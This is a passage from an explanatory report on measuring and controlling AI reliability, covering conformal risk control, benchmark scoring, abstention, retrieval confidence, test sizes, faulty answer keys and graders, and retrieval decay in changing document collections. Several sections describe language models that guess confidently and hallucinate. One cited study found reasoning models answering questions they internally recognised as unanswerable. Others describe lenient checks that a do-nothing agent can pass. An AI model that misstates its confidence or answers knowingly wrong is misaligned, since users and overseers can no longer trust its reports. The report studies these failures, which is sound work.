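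The hospital might let the program act alone when the list has one diagnosis and send longer lists to a doctor. But the 90% applies to all lists together. If half the lists have one diagnosis and the longer ones always include the right answer, the single diagnoses could be right only 80% of the time.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from misses to other losses. As *NL2RCtrl* (2026) sets out the conditions, the loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never rise as the system becomes more cautious, and the most cautious setting must meet the limit. To control wrong answers, an operator can count a loss of 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or declines:

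1. The operator chooses a limit α, say 5%.
2. The operator runs the system on n calibration cases and computes the average loss R at each confidence threshold.
3. The operator picks the lowest threshold for which (nR + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α.

To keep the expected loss on the next case to at most 5%, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers on 999 calibration cases, because (49 + 1) / 1,000 is 5%. The added 1 allows for the worst outcome on the next case.

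The limit is on wrong answers as a share of all cases, so a system that declined 90% of cases and got half of the others wrong would meet it. Raising the threshold can increase or decrease the error rate among answered cases, so the basic method can't control that rate directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes limiting the share of correct labels that a classifier omits. A search service could similarly use the share of relevant documents it left out as the loss.

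Both methods guarantee only average performance on cases like those in the calibration data. Fixed could meet a 10% limit and still fail every question about parental leave. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) offers a version that limits the average loss over the small share of worst cases (the tail), but this doesn't protect any particular case either.

The guarantees also require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. New users, changed documents or a different camera can break this condition, and a threshold that used to work may then let through too many errors. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to such data, but the limit it guarantees loosens as new cases become less like the calibration cases.

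### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always beats declining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still hallucinate (produce plausible falsehoods) after training meant to stop it, because developers choose models and methods by their scores on these tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at best.

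Kalai and colleagues explain the source of the falsehoods statistically. A model first learns to imitate a large collection of text, and it can't work out a birthday it has never seen from patterns in that text. In a simplified setting, they prove that a model's hallucination rate after this stage should be at least about the share of facts that appeared only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument about test scores explains why later training doesn't replace these errors with "I don't know".

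"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%.

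*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring could discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard. Four models were given 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard, each model answered twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. The table shows approximate results without and with the safeguard, calculated from the paper's scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1.

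| Before → after | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 55% → 63% |

A developer who looked only at the share of right answers would reject the safeguard for all four models. But with a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every score. When the questions stated the scoring rule, it helped at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the models never declined to answer and instead used the second answer to choose the better of the two.

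Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher.

### Replies to the incentive argument

The experiment shows that ordinary scoring can make a safeguard look bad, but it doesn't establish that scoring caused the models to guess. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats that causal link as a hypothesis and calls for experiments that randomly assign training rewards and compare the resulting models on the same questions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but don't run an experiment to separate the two.

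Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation. They argue that the transformer, the design behind most language models, continues patterns in text and can't detect that it lacks a fact. On this view, rewards may teach a model to write "I don't know" more often but can't teach it when to do so. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks answers that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests, but the store has to cover the questions people ask.

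Training experiments suggest that rewards can teach a model when to decline. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave the same reward for a right answer as for an expression of uncertainty, and zero for a wrong answer. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in one set, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Declining at random would have left accuracy unchanged. But the model still got about 60% of its attempted answers wrong, so the reward didn't teach it to reliably distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Incentives can move a system along its risk–coverage curve, but improving the curve requires the system to get better at separating its likely right answers from its likely wrong ones.

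Another worry is that penalties could make models too cautious. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, says in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would not be very useful. Such a model would score zero under the proposed scheme, which is poor when the penalty is low but would have been the best score at a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that does well when told the penalty may be less careful in ordinary use.

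At least one prominent test, the AA-Omniscience index from Artificial Analysis, already deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. It awards points for right answers, and scores run from −100 to 100. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index, with 54 to Fable's 46. If the index is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable got about 22% of the questions wrong and Carbon at most about 12%.

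### Questions with no answer

Sometimes the only right response is to decline to answer, because the question leaves out something essential or rests on a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One is about how much of a drug to give a dog, but it omits the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. Others are mathematics and science problems from which the researchers deleted the information needed to solve them.

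In a test of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Another model judged whether each response declined to answer, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Extra training in reasoning made two models decline 24% less often on average than the versions without it, even on mathematics and science questions. They sometimes invented information missing from the question, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

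*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found signs that reasoning models recognised unanswerable questions but answered anyway. A simple classifier could estimate from the models' internal activity whether a question was unanswerable. This is further evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov, at least for questions with flawed wording. The evidence is weaker for questions about obscure facts, where nothing in the question reveals the problem.

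Later work has trained models to follow a stated threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that wrong answers fell quickly as the threshold rose and reached zero at a threshold of 1. Any model can reach zero by declining every question, so the quick fall at lower thresholds is more useful. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds, and presents a method that succeeds.

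### When retrieved documents raise confidence

Retrieving documents can make a model more confident in wrong answers, even though it should help the model recognise what it doesn't know. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models questions from four datasets, each with three passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Across the models and two search methods, average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58, so stated confidence typically differed from accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. Average AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, ranged from 0.55, little better than chance, to 0.68.

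To find the cause, the researchers gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. Adding irrelevant passages raised average confidence and lowered AUROC by 8.6% for one model and 15.7% for the other. Passages on the right topic but without enough information also raised confidence. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same as without them, but ECE rose by 31.6% and 35.1%.

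Other experiments show that the effect depends on what else the model reads. In *I Don't Know* (2026), a GPT-based RAG system answered 22 of 30 questions confidently when it had relevant documents and 19 of 30 when the documents were incomplete. With only irrelevant documents, GPT-based systems expressed uncertainty in 114 of 120 runs. The systems seem to have detected irrelevant documents easily but hardly ever detected missing information in relevant ones. Adding a step that made the system reflect on its certainty reduced confident answers to as few as 6 with incomplete documents, but also to as few as 12 with relevant ones.

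Irrelevant text can also lower a system's confidence. In *URAG* (2026), researchers added ten random documents to the ten that a search had retrieved, and most RAG methods became less accurate and less certain on two of three test sets. When accuracy falls, it is better for certainty to fall too, because a confidence threshold could then catch some of the new errors.

Misleading documents are a harder problem. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 gave wrong answers more confidently as the share of misleading passages increased, noticeably so even when only one in three was misleading. Telling a model to decline when unsure may not help much. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), which tested small models, the best prompt reduced the average area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where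 lower is better) only from 0.451 to 0.430.

Training on examples of bad retrieval works somewhat better. Liu and colleagues trained their models on about 2,000 examples in which the model first judged whether each passage was useful, then answered and stated its confidence. ECE improved by 10.9% on questions like those in training and by 8.0% on other kinds of questions.

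## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

Suppose an assistant declines every question it is unsure about and answers the other 1,000 in a test correctly. It could still have a failure rate of one in 500 on the questions it answers, because a system with that rate gets through 1,000 questions without an error 14% of the time. A claim that the assistant is reliable therefore needs an upper limit on its failure rate as well as a score.

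### A test with no failures

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.3%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing those trials without a failure.

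If the test has one failure, the limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of at most one failure in n trials, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, falls to 5%. This rate is about 4.7/n, so a single failure in 2,995 trials raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.16%.

| Claimed reliability | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
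| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The tester has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. A tester who plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742 gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Good systems can easily fail these tests. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. A developer who has to demonstrate 99.9% reliability therefore needs a system considerably more reliable than that.

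### Failure rates too low to test

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't establish the very low failure rates required of systems such as flight controls. If the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even when testing 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

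Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian argument, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. If the observer starts with no view about the failure rate and sees a program run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving even odds to a billion more.

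Few AI companies need to show anything close to one failure in a billion hours, but even much weaker claims can take a long time to test if people have to check the answers. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each answer, testing a claim of 99.9% reliability takes about 500 hours, and testing 99.99% takes about 5,000. Automatic checking makes larger tests possible. Loh and Lee could run more than four million trials of their vector index because exact search supplied the correct results.

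In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test software and whatever judges the answers could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the other evidence available.

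### Evidence besides testing

A tester can count evidence from before the test. In a simple Bayesian version, this evidence counts as b extra trials without a failure. After n real trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/(b + n)). A team whose earlier evidence counts as 2,000 trials needs 995 more without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

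The difficulty is justifying b. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its reliability target in all n of its previous uses. For someone with no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Even that figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for AI models, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained in the same way can behave differently outside the standard test. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain part of reliability claims and want to treat the experts' confidence formally.

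Formal proof can replace testing for some properties. Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Proof-checking software helps with mistakes but not with mismatches. Many AI tasks have no formal description to start from. For example, nobody can write down mathematically what makes an answer about parental leave correct. Proof works better for narrow properties, such as how often Loh and Lee's index misses nearby vectors.

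Testers can also make failures more frequent. Pan and colleagues describe three ways: running more tasks in less time, using harder or corrupted inputs, or making the surroundings worse, for example with faulty tools. Such tests are good at finding failures, but they don't directly give a failure rate for ordinary use. Engineers can test a beam under a heavier load than it will ever carry because they understand how load affects it. Software more often fails on a particular combination of events, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, so there may be no equivalent of load.

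A tester who knows how common the hard cases are can conclude more from testing them. If ambiguous requests make up 1% of real use, testing 299 of them without a failure indicates that they fail at most 1% of the time and add at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But the other 99% of requests need their own test, and showing that they fail less than 0.1% of the time takes another 2,995 trials without a failure.

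Reliability growth models use the record of past repairs to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest one. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the failure rate required for flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

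Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can rule that out directly. Retraining is a particular concern because it can change answers that were already right.

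### Unrepresentative and related cases

The 3/n limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 2% of real questions concern a type of contract that the test omits, and the assistant gets all of them wrong. It could pass all 2,995 trials and still fail on 2% of real questions, twenty times the limit. A random sample of 2,995 real questions would have included about 60 on that type of contract.

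The limit also assumes that failures are independent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents for harmful side effects, such as sending an email nobody asked for. Its 201 tasks come from only 47 templates, each reused with different names, data and wording, so the paper treats templates rather than tasks as the unit for its statistics. For an agent that passed all 201 tasks, the limit on the failure rate would be 1.5% if the tasks were independent, but 6.2% if tasks from the same template always succeeded or failed together.

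The effective number of independent cases usually lies in between. It is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of cases, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With a correlation of 0.5, the 201 tasks would count as about 76 independent ones, and the limit would be about 3.9%.

Related failures can also make a trend look more certain than it is. In the California driving records, Pan and colleagues estimated that Waymo's rate of disengagements per mile fell by 2.1% a month. If disengagements were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be 1.1 percentage points, and the estimated decline would be weak evidence of improvement. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independence would imply. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the data no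 longer showed a clear improvement.

### Wrong answer keys

Some apparent model failures are caused by mistakes in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen benchmarks so that the remaining errors would be the models' own. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong according to the answer key. They then corrected wrong answers in the keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

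Cleaning a sample of 300 arithmetic word problems from a benchmark called SVAMP removed 27 questions and corrected three answer keys. One question stated that there were 14 bags of cookies and then asked how many bags there were, but the key gave the answer as 2. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so about three-quarters of the apparent failures came from faults in the benchmark. On Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, cleaning removed only about 10% of the errors, so most were real.

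Even a perfect score on a cleaned benchmark supports only a modest claim. OpenAI's o1 made no errors on the 273 SVAMP problems left after cleaning, which supports the claim that its failure rate on such problems is at most 1.1%. The cleaning would also have missed any question on which every model gave the same wrong answer as the answer key.

Errors in agent benchmarks can be more common. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists corrections to the answer keys of 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. One key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allowed this only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer didn't want to do. Other keys accepted only one order of actions when several were valid. The paper also reports that 31 of the 50 customer instructions lacked necessary detail.

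| Average success over three runs | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

The corrections moved GPT-5 from last place to first. They covered both keys and instructions, so the scores don't show how much of the change came from each.

Wrong answer keys also distort measures of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compared the full set of airline tasks with the 26 sound ones. Calibration was noticeably better on the sound tasks, because an agent looks overconfident when its correct answer is marked wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. A wrong key can make an agent look consistent by turning a task it always gets right into one it always fails.

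People who check the same benchmark may also disagree about which tasks have wrong answer keys. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) left out airline tasks with wrong keys, which raised a GPT-4o agent's pass^5 from 0.20 to 0.29. Judging by the scores, the study left out 16 tasks, while Cuadron and colleagues listed 24.

An answer key with 1% of its answers wrong is too inaccurate to support claims about rare failures. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 1,000 questions and the test reports 10 failures. The system may have answered every question correctly and been marked wrong only on the 10 questions where the key was wrong. Or it may have made 20 errors, with 10 reported as failures and 10 missed because it gave the same wrong answers as the key. The measured failure rate of 1% is therefore consistent with a true rate on these questions from 0% to 2%, before any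 allowance for chance.

A person can quickly recheck the 10 reported failures. Wrong answers that the key accepted are harder to find because they are among the 990 passes. If the person checks a random sample of n passes and finds no mistakes, the upper limit on the share of mistaken passes is again about 3/n.

### Errors by graders

Many answers need a grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model. If the grader rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, a system with a true failure rate f has a measured failure rate of:

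m = f(1 − b) + (1 − f)a

Suppose a grader wrongly fails 10% of correct outputs (a) and wrongly passes 10% of incorrect ones (b). A system with a true failure rate of 1% then has a measured failure rate (m) of 10.8%, and a system with a true rate of 2% has a measured rate of 11.6%. The tester can estimate the true rate as (m − a) / (1 − a − b), but only with very accurate values for a and b. An error of one percentage point in a changes the estimate by about 1.2 points, which is more than the 1% failure rate the tester is trying to measure.

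Current AI graders make errors on this scale, as the one in ShellBench did. Their verdicts can also vary when they grade the same answer again, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found in LiveMCPBench, where an AI model both writes and applies the grading criteria. Grading each answer several times reduces random errors, but not mistakes that the grader makes every time.

Fixed programs give the same verdict each time, but that verdict can be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes a customer who asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and add up the cost of the others. The agent made every required change and correctly gave the total as $708. The program failed the agent because the expected total, $1,628, included the reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

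Programs that check results can also be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) examined τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found 24 airline tasks in which the correct solution makes no change to the database. On these tasks, the program can't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 incorrect solutions. These were designed to be nearly correct, so the tests would probably catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes.

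### More cases or more runs?

A tester could use 3,000 runs to try 3,000 cases once each or 100 cases 30 times each. Testing more cases shows how well the system handles the range of requests it will receive, while repeating each case shows whether it succeeds every time on the same request. If 100 cases all pass 30 times, the failure rate on those cases is probably below 0.1%. But if each case either always passes or always fails, the test contains only 100 independent results, and up to 3% of new cases could fail.

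For N cases with k runs each, the variance of the measured average is:

B/N + W/(Nk)

B is the variance of the success probabilities pᵢ across cases, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures variation between runs of the same case. More runs per case reduce only the second term. For Fixed, W is zero, so repeating a case adds nothing to the estimate of the average. For Random, B is zero, so another run of an old case is as useful as a new case, though the tester wouldn't know that in advance.

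GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench imply that B is about 0.147 and W about 0.088. For a system like that, 3,000 runs would give the following results:

| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error of average success | Largest k for which the tester can estimate pass^k directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.9 points | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.3 points | 3 |
| 600 | 5 | 1.7 points | 5 |
| 100 | 30 | 3.9 points | 30 |

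One run per case gives the best estimate of the average if adding a case costs nothing extra. But someone usually has to write each case and check its answer key. If that costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per case for estimating the average is about √(cW/B). For Astra, this is three or four runs if preparing a case costs as much as 20 runs. Comparing two versions on the same cases can take fewer cases, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

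A tester who wants both the average and pass^5 can divide the runs unevenly, for example by running 2,000 cases once and then running a random 250 of them four more times each, which also comes to 3,000 runs. The first runs estimate average success with a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the 250 repeated cases give an estimate of pass^5. Repeating only the failures would miss cases that passed once but would fail on another run.

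## How does retrieval get worse as the collection changes?

As a company adds, replaces and deletes documents in the months after testing its assistant, retrieval can get worse even if the language model hasn't changed. Some causes are in the index and others are in the documents.

### Items that no search can reach

A search of a graph index such as HNSW can't find an item that no other item links to, even if that item links to many others. The only exception is the item where every search starts.

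Ordinary updates can create such items. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, trace the problem to the way HNSW replaces an item:

1. When someone deletes an item, the index marks it as deleted but leaves it in the graph.
2. When a new item arrives, it takes over the deleted item's storage.
3. The index chooses new links for each of the deleted item's neighbours. Each item can have only a limited number of links, so some old links disappear.
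4. If one of those was the only link to some other item, searches can no longer reach that item.

Researchers repeatedly deleted a random 5% of a million image descriptors and put them back. After 3,000 rounds, 3% to 4% of the items were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. Searching more thoroughly didn't help, because no path led to the unreachable items.

This test was severe because the researchers replaced the collection 150 times over and never deleted an item that was already unreachable, so lost items could only accumulate. But on another collection, whose vectors had 960 dimensions instead of 128, a similar share became unreachable after replacements equal to only twice the collection's size.

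Even a 3% fall in recall can mean that nobody finds a particular item, such as the page on parental leave. Standard test queries may not reveal the loss. Xiao and colleagues had only 1,000 queries for one collection and 200 for another, so they searched for every stored item using its own vector.

According to *SHINE* (2025), operators commonly rebuild an HNSW index after a certain number of deletions. Xiao and colleagues instead put items that searches of the main index can't reach into a small backup index, and search both indexes. They also change fewer links during each replacement, which makes updates two to four times as fast and leaves fewer items unreachable.

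Deletions are hard to repair because links run one way. Liu, He and Tang (2026) explain in *Efficient and Effective In-place Graph-based Vector Index Updates* that a deleted item's record lists the items it links to, but finding the items that link to it requires scanning the whole index. Their system, Yi, avoids the scan by keeping the records of deleted items for a while. When a later update touches an item that links to a deleted one, Yi replaces that link with links to the deleted item's neighbours.

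Recall stayed high while Yi replaced 30 million of the 100 million vectors in an index. It fell when the researchers deleted half of a smaller collection without adding anything, even though they ran a full scan after each round of deletions. New items therefore appear to help keep the graph connected. Recall was also less stable when the new items came from different regions of the vector space than the old ones.

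How vectors are deleted also affects recall. In *MERIT* (2026), deleting half the vectors lowered recall from 0.9962 to 0.9883 with one deletion method, while recall stayed stable with another. The drop is less than one percentage point, but the share of missed neighbours roughly tripled.

### Two embedding models in one index

A company that adopts a better embedding model normally has to recompute the embedding of every stored document, because distances between vectors from different models mean little. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) tested the effect of re-embedding only half of an agent's stored memories. With the old embeddings, the agent answered 42.6% of questions about those memories correctly. Re-embedding all of them raised this by 11.9 points, but re-embedding half raised it by only 5.0.

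Both models produced lists of 1,024 numbers, so the mixed index caused no error message. Someone watching the average would have seen an improvement, even though the memories stored as old vectors had become harder to find. The paper recommends building a separate index and switching to it only when it is complete.

*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) instead converts each new query into the old model's space, so the company can keep its old index. This recovered 95% to 99% of the recall that full re-embedding would give. That may not justify the upgrade. If a new model would raise recall from 0.80 to 0.84, an adapter that recovered 95% of the new figure would give 0.798, slightly less than before. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) also points out that reusing the old index only postpones re-embedding for a company that wants to migrate completely.

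### More documents competing for ten places

A growing collection can make retrieval worse even if the index finds the nearest vectors perfectly. Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar first noticed this in a chatbot at the Wyoming Department of Transportation (*When More Documents Hurt RAG*, 2026). They took 32 questions, kept in the index the 16 documents that answered them, and added other documents at random.

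As the collection grew from 54 documents to 1,128, the share of the top ten passages that came from the right documents fell from 76% to 28%, and recall of those documents fell from 97.5% to 75%. The right documents were all still in the index, but passages from other documents were closer to the questions and displaced some of theirs from the top ten.

Small categories tended to lose the most places in the top results. The design manuals supplied 1.6% of the passages, and on average 53% of the top results for questions about them came from other categories. For the construction manuals, which supplied 7.5% of the passages, the average was 10%. Subedi and colleagues found the same general pattern in the collections of six other state agencies.

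Searching only one category for each question can help, but the search may miss the answer if the category is wrong. On one of the other test collections, this approach lowered the share of correct answers by 21.8 percentage points. Combining a search of likely categories with a search of the whole collection never significantly reduced correctness. On the Wyoming questions, however, more precise retrieval did not significantly increase the number of correct answers.

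Results also got worse in other tests as collections grew. In *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025), the accuracy of standard RAG on complex reasoning fell from 58.6% to 43.2% as the collection grew from the size of a single book. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), adding 900,000 long web articles to 100,000 documents lowered the accuracy of every search agent, in one case from 77% to 69%. But *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025) found that the retrieved passages became steadily more likely to contain the answer as the collection grew.

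These results are compatible. In the Wyoming test, the answers were already in the collection, so extra documents could only compete with them. When a collection lacks the answer, new documents may supply it. Growth can therefore help people with new questions while making old questions harder to answer. An average would combine the two effects.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) measured how wrong passages affect answers by replacing each retrieved passage with a random one at a fixed probability. The table shows averages over four configurations, each tested on the same 500 questions. The hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one passage came from the right source, and F1 measures how closely the words of the answer match the reference.

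| Probability of replacement | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.548 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.442 |

Both measures fell gradually, by about a fifth between the first row and the last. The effect may differ in size in current systems, because the model that wrote the answers was small and old. Random passages are also easier to recognise as irrelevant than the plausible ones that a growing collection adds.

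Retrieving more passages did not reliably solve the problem. In runs without replacement, going from two passages to five raised the hit rate from 0.726 to 0.834 but lowered F1 from 0.510 to 0.426. The model could handle only about 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so longer prompts may have overloaded it.

### Documents that have gone out of date

A document can become wrong without anyone editing it. If a company extends its parental leave but leaves the old policy in the collection, the assistant may retrieve the old policy and repeat it.

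In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance or rules in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They selected questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then gave it one outdated document. A Qwen model got 37% of its 51 questions wrong, and a Llama model got 30% of its 53 wrong. When instructed to follow the document, they got 75% and 66% wrong. In a stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given an outdated document.

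Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so the problem is that they don't distinguish well enough between current and outdated ones. Giving them the relevant dates made only a small difference. But when the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model changed its answer appropriately in all 50 cases tested.

Ranking newer documents higher reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates can push outdated documents up the ranking. *HoH* (2025) found that outdated passages lowered accuracy even when current ones were also retrieved, and that outdated passages alone did more harm than retrieving nothing relevant. A company is safer removing a superseded policy, or recording the date it lapsed, than relying on the model to detect that it is outdated.

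### Machine-written text

AI-written articles can take over search results without lowering accuracy. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then added 20 AI-written articles per question, one at a time. These articles combined material from the original pages and included keywords to help them rank well.

When these AI-written articles made up 67% of the documents, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. Accuracy went from 68.2% to 67.7% with a keyword ranker, and from 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model did the ranking. This isn't surprising, because 67% of the AI-written articles were factually correct by the researchers' test, compared with 52% of the original pages. The results did, however, come from fewer independent sources. Articles based on the same ten pages can repeat the same mistake,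 so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

In a second experiment, the added articles contained plausible false facts. The language-model ranker kept nearly all of these articles out of the top ten results. With the keyword ranker, they made up 19% of the top ten, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The drop was small partly because the model writing the answers almost never cited them.

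False text lowers accuracy much more when the model has nothing better to use. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5-mini's accuracy on one dataset was 82.2% with clean passages and 36.5% with polluted ones. A system that still finds some good passages may therefore seem to handle pollution well until it stops finding them.

### Answers that change while accuracy hardly moves

Many individual answers can change when a collection grows, even if average accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 400 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, along with the top eight documents for each from a web collection. They enlarged the collection from one shard (a fixed portion) to seven and kept the model, prompt and search method the same. The model answered each question twice with each version of the collection. A language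 model that wasn't told which version each answer came from then judged which answers meant the same thing.

Accuracy, measured by exact match with a reference answer, fell by only 1.50 percentage points. But answers from different versions disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time. Two answers from the same version disagreed 10.9% of the time, so about half of this disagreement would have occurred without any update. Ning and Li call the remaining 10.25 points excess answer churn:

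excess churn = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within a version

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a question, both before and after an update. An answer from the old version will disagree with one from the new version half the time, even though the update didn't change the probabilities. Two answers from the same version will also disagree half the time, so the excess disagreement between versions is zero. If the model always gave one answer before the update and the other afterwards, the excess would be 100 percentage points.

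The correction matters even more when testers compare wording. When minor formatting differences are ignored, 81.2% of answers differed between versions, but 74.8% differed within a version, a difference of 6.4 points.

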